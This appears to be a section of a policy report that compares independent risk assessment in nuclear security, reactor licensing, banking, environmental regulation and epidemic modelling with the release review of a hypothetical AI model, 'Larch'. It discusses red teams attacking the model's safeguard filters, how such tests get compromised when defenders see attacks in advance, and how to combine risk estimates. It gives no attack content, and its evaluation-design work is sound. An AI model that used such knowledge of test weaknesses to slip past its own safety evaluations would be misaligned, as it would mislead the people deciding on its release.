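Guards could also pick up clues about the attack beforehand, which weakened the exercises. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed the attackers' targets. In another, guards could watch the attackers getting into position. The attacks GAO saw also tended to begin soon after the agreed start time, which made them easier to anticipate.

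### One contractor on both sides

Before 2001, the mock attackers were guards from the plant under test, guards from other plants, or police officers. Trial exercises after the September 11 attacks showed that these teams were not always good enough at attacking. The NRC then decided that the industry should create a permanent, well-trained team. Plant owners were reluctant, partly because they feared that such a team would become more skilled than the attackers in the design basis threat.

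In June 2004, the Nuclear Energy Institute gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. Members of Congress and campaigners objected that Wackenhut's attackers could go easy on Wackenhut's guards. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) lists three commitments that the institute made in response:

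1. The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, and no longer to the head of the division that supplied the guards.
2. The attackers would come from plants guarded by Wackenhut and from plants guarded by its competitors.
3. No attacker would take part in an exercise at his or her home plant.

The institute could check the second and third commitments against the team's roster, but it had only the chief executive's word for the first. All three were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. About a third of the attackers came from other companies. In March 2006, the executive who had run the attacking team moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut, which shows that a separation between reporting lines can be short-lived.

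The Inspector General concluded that the industry had taken reasonable steps but could not guarantee complete separation. His investigators watched exercises at three plants and found no sign of cheating. This is weak evidence that the conflict was harmless, because they watched few exercises and the participants knew they were being watched. The NRC also kept control of the most important parts of the test. It chose the targets, approved the attack plans, had its contractors follow the attackers, and judged the results. These controls probably did more to keep the tests fair than Wackenhut's reporting lines.

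In June 2003, the DOE offered an arrangement with less conflict of interest. It would supply the mock attackers itself, probably from a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants. The NRC's staff left the offer out of the paper that set out the commissioners' options, and the chairman and two commissioners told investigators they didn't recall hearing about it. Only two companies bid for the industry's contract. AI developers choose from a similarly small pool of experts, so they may have to manage some conflicts of interest they cannot avoid.

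Investigators found cheating in a June 2003 test at Y-12, a DOE nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. The official report is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). According to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*, two Wackenhut guard supervisors had seen computer simulations of the attacks a day early, which made the results "tainted and unreliable". More than 30 current and former guards described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s.

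The problem persisted nine years later. After intruders breached security at Y-12 in July 2012, the DOE sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. One inspector found what he identified as a copy of the test in the patrol vehicle of the guard escorting him, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*.

In both cases the defenders had seen the test in advance, which can happen even when the attackers are fully independent. A separate red team for Larch would also be ineffective if the people who build the filters could get its harmful requests beforehand and train the filters on them.

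The NRC is now giving up much of its role. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Plant owners will then run the exercises, and the decision calls for the NRC to observe a single one. The staff had also proposed letting owners draft the attack scenario, subject to approval, and cutting annual inspection time from 287 hours to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

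NRC staff acknowledge that inspectors still find deficiencies, including ineffective exercises, at plants they have tested several times before. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, by a longstanding critic of the NRC, argues that the changes undo nearly all of what the agency tightened after the 2001 attacks. The NRC must report the exercise results to Congress every year, so it may be possible to compare them before and after the changes. But if plants do better once their owners write the scenarios, that may be because the tests have become easier.

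### Conservative assumptions and best estimates in reactor licensing

A reactor's designers and owner must also show that it would survive accidents, and for this the NRC reviews calculations instead of staging attacks. In one standard scenario, a large pipe breaks, the reactor loses its cooling water, and emergency pumps must cool the fuel before its metal casing exceeds 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The owner or manufacturer does the calculation, and NRC staff check it, sometimes with their own computer programs.

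Rules from 1974 required the calculation to use fixed pessimistic assumptions. For instance, engineers had to assume that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power, and that the fuel produced 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. A regulator can easily check whether an owner has used the required numbers, and nobody has to work out how uncertain each one is. This makes fixed assumptions useful when data are scarce or when a plant has a lot of margin.

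The result is hard to interpret, though, because nobody knows how far it is from what would happen. Caution also accumulates across the inputs (see the section on theory). And pessimistic assumptions about one accident don't protect against another that the engineers have neglected. Regulators had focused mostly on large pipe breaks, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor malfunction and a valve that stuck open.

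In 1988, after years of experiments on reactor cooling, the NRC began to allow a second method, in which engineers use realistic assumptions, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability (95% in NRC guidance) that the temperature will stay within the limit. One common way to do this takes 59 runs of the computer program. In each run, the engineers draw every uncertain input at random from its plausible range. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the highest of the 59 temperatures is an upper estimate of that percentile with slightly more than 95% confidence. If it is under the limit, the reactor passes. The extra work is most worthwhile when a calculation with fixed assumptions comes out close to the limit.

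Larch's developer could do the same with its risk calculation. It would randomly draw values for the number of attackers, their patience, the help they get from Larch and the time they need to evade the filters, repeat this 59 times, and compare the highest result with its limit. This would avoid assuming the worst value for every input at once, provided the draws kept any correlations between inputs. But the 95% confidence applies only if the ranges are right. Reactor engineers can measure the behavior of hot fuel in a test rig, while the developer has to ask experts how long a criminal would persist. If all 59 draws assume a novice, the highest result will understate the risk from a skilled attacker.

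Jackson and colleagues trace quantified risk assessment to a 1975 NRC study of reactor safety. Its analysts broke a catastrophe into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and worked out how they could combine. Jackson and colleagues caution that this method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but that general-purpose AI can fail in ways nobody has listed.

The NRC continues to move away from fixed rules. In July 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal to change how the agency licenses reactors. Its aims include more flexibility and more "risk-informed" decisions, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

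### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose on loans and trades, and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two US bank regulators, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on this danger. Its central idea was "effective challenge", in which objective and informed people criticise a model and can get it changed.

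According to the regulators, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they are separate from the developers and their pay doesn't depend on approving the model. They also need enough technical knowledge to find the model's flaws, and enough authority or support from senior managers to get them fixed. A second team at an AI company could easily meet one or two of these conditions and fail the third. The surveillance analysts in the credit-rating study, for example, seem to have had the incentives and competence to find problems but little influence over the ratings.

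SR 11-7 applied the same idea to validation, which checks that a model works as intended. In general, validators should not have developed the model, should not use it, and should have no stake in the result. But the regulators treated independence as a way to get incentives right. They accepted that developers might be best placed to do some of the validation, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and did further checks. They also wanted banks to judge independence by what validators did, not only by whom they reported to.

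JPMorgan Chase had a separate group for reviewing models when it lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in the 2012 "London Whale" affair. That January, the group had approved a new model that roughly halved the portfolio's estimated risk. The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found that the reviewers had been under pressure to finish quickly and had required only limited comparison with past results. The model also relied on spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The reviewers were independent of the model's developer but did not check the model thoroughly.

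Validators check the bank's estimate of the danger. The bank's main protection against losses is its capital, which the Federal Reserve tests separately for large banks. In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession and uses its own models to project each bank's losses. A regulator that tested Larch this way would supply both the threat model and a second estimate of the risk.

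Regulators replaced SR 11-7 and several related documents on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC issued the same guidance as *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and a summary of that version still emphasises "effective independent challenge".

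But banks now have more freedom to decide what that means. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, though the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. AI developers can therefore borrow the principle of effective challenge from banking, but banking has no current rules for assessing systems like theirs.

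Banks can also test their estimates far more often than AI developers can. If a bank's model implies that losses will exceed a certain amount on 5% of trading days, the bank should see about 12 or 13 such days in a year of 250 trading days. If it sees 30, the model is almost certainly wrong. Larch's developer has no comparable daily record of attempted attacks, because it wouldn't detect most of them.

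### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

In the early 1980s, many people suspected US agencies of adjusting their scientific estimates of the risks from cancer-causing chemicals to fit the rules they wanted to make. Congress asked for a study of whether a separate institution should make those estimates. A National Research Council committee answered in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

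The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Scientists first ask whether a chemical causes harm, then how the harm depends on the dose, then how much of the chemical people are exposed to, and finally combine these findings to describe the risk. Risk management is the later decision about what to do, which also depends on costs, technology and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management clearly distinct so that nobody could present a political choice as a scientific finding.

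The committee nevertheless advised against moving risk assessment to a separate institution. Assessors need to know which decisions their work will inform, and managers need to understand the limits of the assessments, so an institutional barrier could make the assessments slower and less relevant. The committee also thought that the main problem was a lack of scientific knowledge, which reorganisation would not fix. It recommended public written assessments, review by independent scientists, and common guidelines for the assumptions that assessors make where evidence is lacking.

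Applied to AI, the Red Book's distinction separates the assessors from the person who decides on the release, not capability estimates from safeguard validation. If anything, these correspond to different steps of a single risk assessment. The capability estimate is like the study of how harmful a dose would be, and safeguard validation helps establish how much of the capability gets through to attackers. The committee did not ask for different organisations to do these steps, and was more concerned that someone combine them properly at the end.

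By 2009, some major assessments by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had taken more than ten years, and the results didn't always help with the decision. In *Science and Decisions*, another National Research Council committee kept the conceptual distinction but changed the order of the work. It recommended that managers, scientists and affected people begin by discussing the problem and the available options. The scientists should then design an assessment that can distinguish between those options, without letting the managers influence its findings. The committee also wanted the EPA to state its default assumptions openly, and to depart from one only when the evidence for an alternative was clearly better.

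Larch's developer might be choosing between a public release, a release to vetted laboratories, and a delay. Under the 2009 approach, it would set out these options before testing began, so the red team would know that it also had to attack the identity checks that vetted access depends on. A red team instructed only after the capability tests might spend its whole budget on the public filters.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar division between assessing risks and managing them, for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of very advanced AI. A risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. An internal audit team would scrutinise the project's risk management. A board of technical experts, with legal authority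 from Congress, could approve or reject key decisions, such as whether to train a new model.

Under this plan, technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to the board, the auditors and the risk monitors. They would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in training computation, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for stopping work. Staff who disagreed about a risk could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

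The plan addresses several of the problems found at AI companies. Under Amazon's policy, for example, three executives are told when a model crosses a threshold, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse would have staff report long before that point, to people with no product to launch. But the risk monitors would still rely on technical staff for information, much as METR relied on Anthropic's records. They would also have to judge both capabilities and safeguards, since the probability of catastrophe depends on both. The proposal is therefore a stronger argument for independence from the developers than for separating the two assessments.

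### Combining independent epidemic and climate models

During the Covid-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups built their own models to forecast deaths in the US. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected their forecasts every week and combined them. Cramer and colleagues found in 2022 that the combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any of the individual models. Errors that groups make independently tend to cancel out when their forecasts are combined.

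A related project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, made projections months ahead. Its organisers gave every team the same scenarios, with agreed assumptions about matters such as vaccination and new variants, and each team used its own model to work out the consequences. The combined projections were more reliable than any single model while the assumptions held. Howerton and colleagues (2023) found that the assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant made the scenarios out of date. After that, having many models helped little because they all started from the same mistaken assumption.

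Climate scientists have a similar problem with models that look more independent than they are. Research centres run their models on the same emissions scenarios, and policymakers often see the average and spread of the results. But the centres also share code, data and theories. Pennell and Reichler (2011) examined 24 climate models and calculated that, because their errors were similar, the models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

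A simple formula shows why small similarities matter so much. If *n* estimates are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 24 estimates, a correlation *ρ* of only 0.09 reduces the effective number to about eight. As the number of estimates *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ* but never exceeds it.

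Suppose ten teams each estimate how much Larch would help an attacker, and each is right to within a factor of 3.2 about two-thirds of the time. If their errors were independent, the average of their estimates on the log scale would be right to within a factor of 1.4 about two-thirds of the time. If they all used the developer's threat model and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the factor would be 2.5. A thousand such teams would only reduce it to 2.4, so the developer would gain more from adding one team with a different threat model than from adding hundreds with the same one.

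How the developer combines the estimates also matters. Suppose one team thinks that releasing Larch would add between 0.01 and 0.03 successful attacks a year, and another thinks it would add between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging the ends of the two ranges on the log scale gives roughly 0.03 to 0.09, which neither team believes. The Scenario Modeling Hub combined estimates in a way that preserved disagreement. If the developer did the same and trusted both teams equally, it would report a 50% chance that the figure was in the lower range and a 50% chance that it was in the higher one. Release reviewers could then see that the decision depended on which team was right, and try to find out why the teams disagreed.

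The same team of epidemic modellers usually estimates both the danger and the protection, projecting how a disease will spread and how many deaths a vaccine would prevent. Independence comes from having several teams make both estimates. This resembles the arrangement in the theory section, where two teams each estimate both *h* and *b*. The pandemic evidence suggests that this approach works well when many capable groups have access to the data. Few AI developers would give dozens of outside groups a model without safeguards before its release, and the groups would need far more expertise in weapons and hacking than most have.

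### Where the comparisons with AI break down

| Field | What it separates | What the assessors still share | Where the analogy to AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | The regulator defines the attack, owners provide the guards, and mock attackers test them | The official definition of the attack | A plant has a limited set of targets at one site, while a single published jailbreak can help many attackers do many kinds of harm |
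| Reactor licensing | Owners and manufacturers calculate what would happen in an accident, and the regulator checks | The list of accidents and much of the experimental data | Pipes don't look for weaknesses in the cooling system, and engineers can measure how fuel heats up |
| Banking | One group builds a financial model and another validates it | An employer and the market data | Banks can compare many of their estimates with actual losses every day, and validators mostly recheck one estimate |
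| Environmental regulation | Scientists assess the risk and managers choose the response, often within one agency | Default assumptions where evidence is missing | A chemical doesn't become more toxic as people get better at using it, whereas better elicitation can make an AI model more dangerous |
| Epidemic and climate policy | Several teams each model both the danger and the response | Scenarios, data and sometimes computer code | Outside groups can build their own models from public data, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased AI model |
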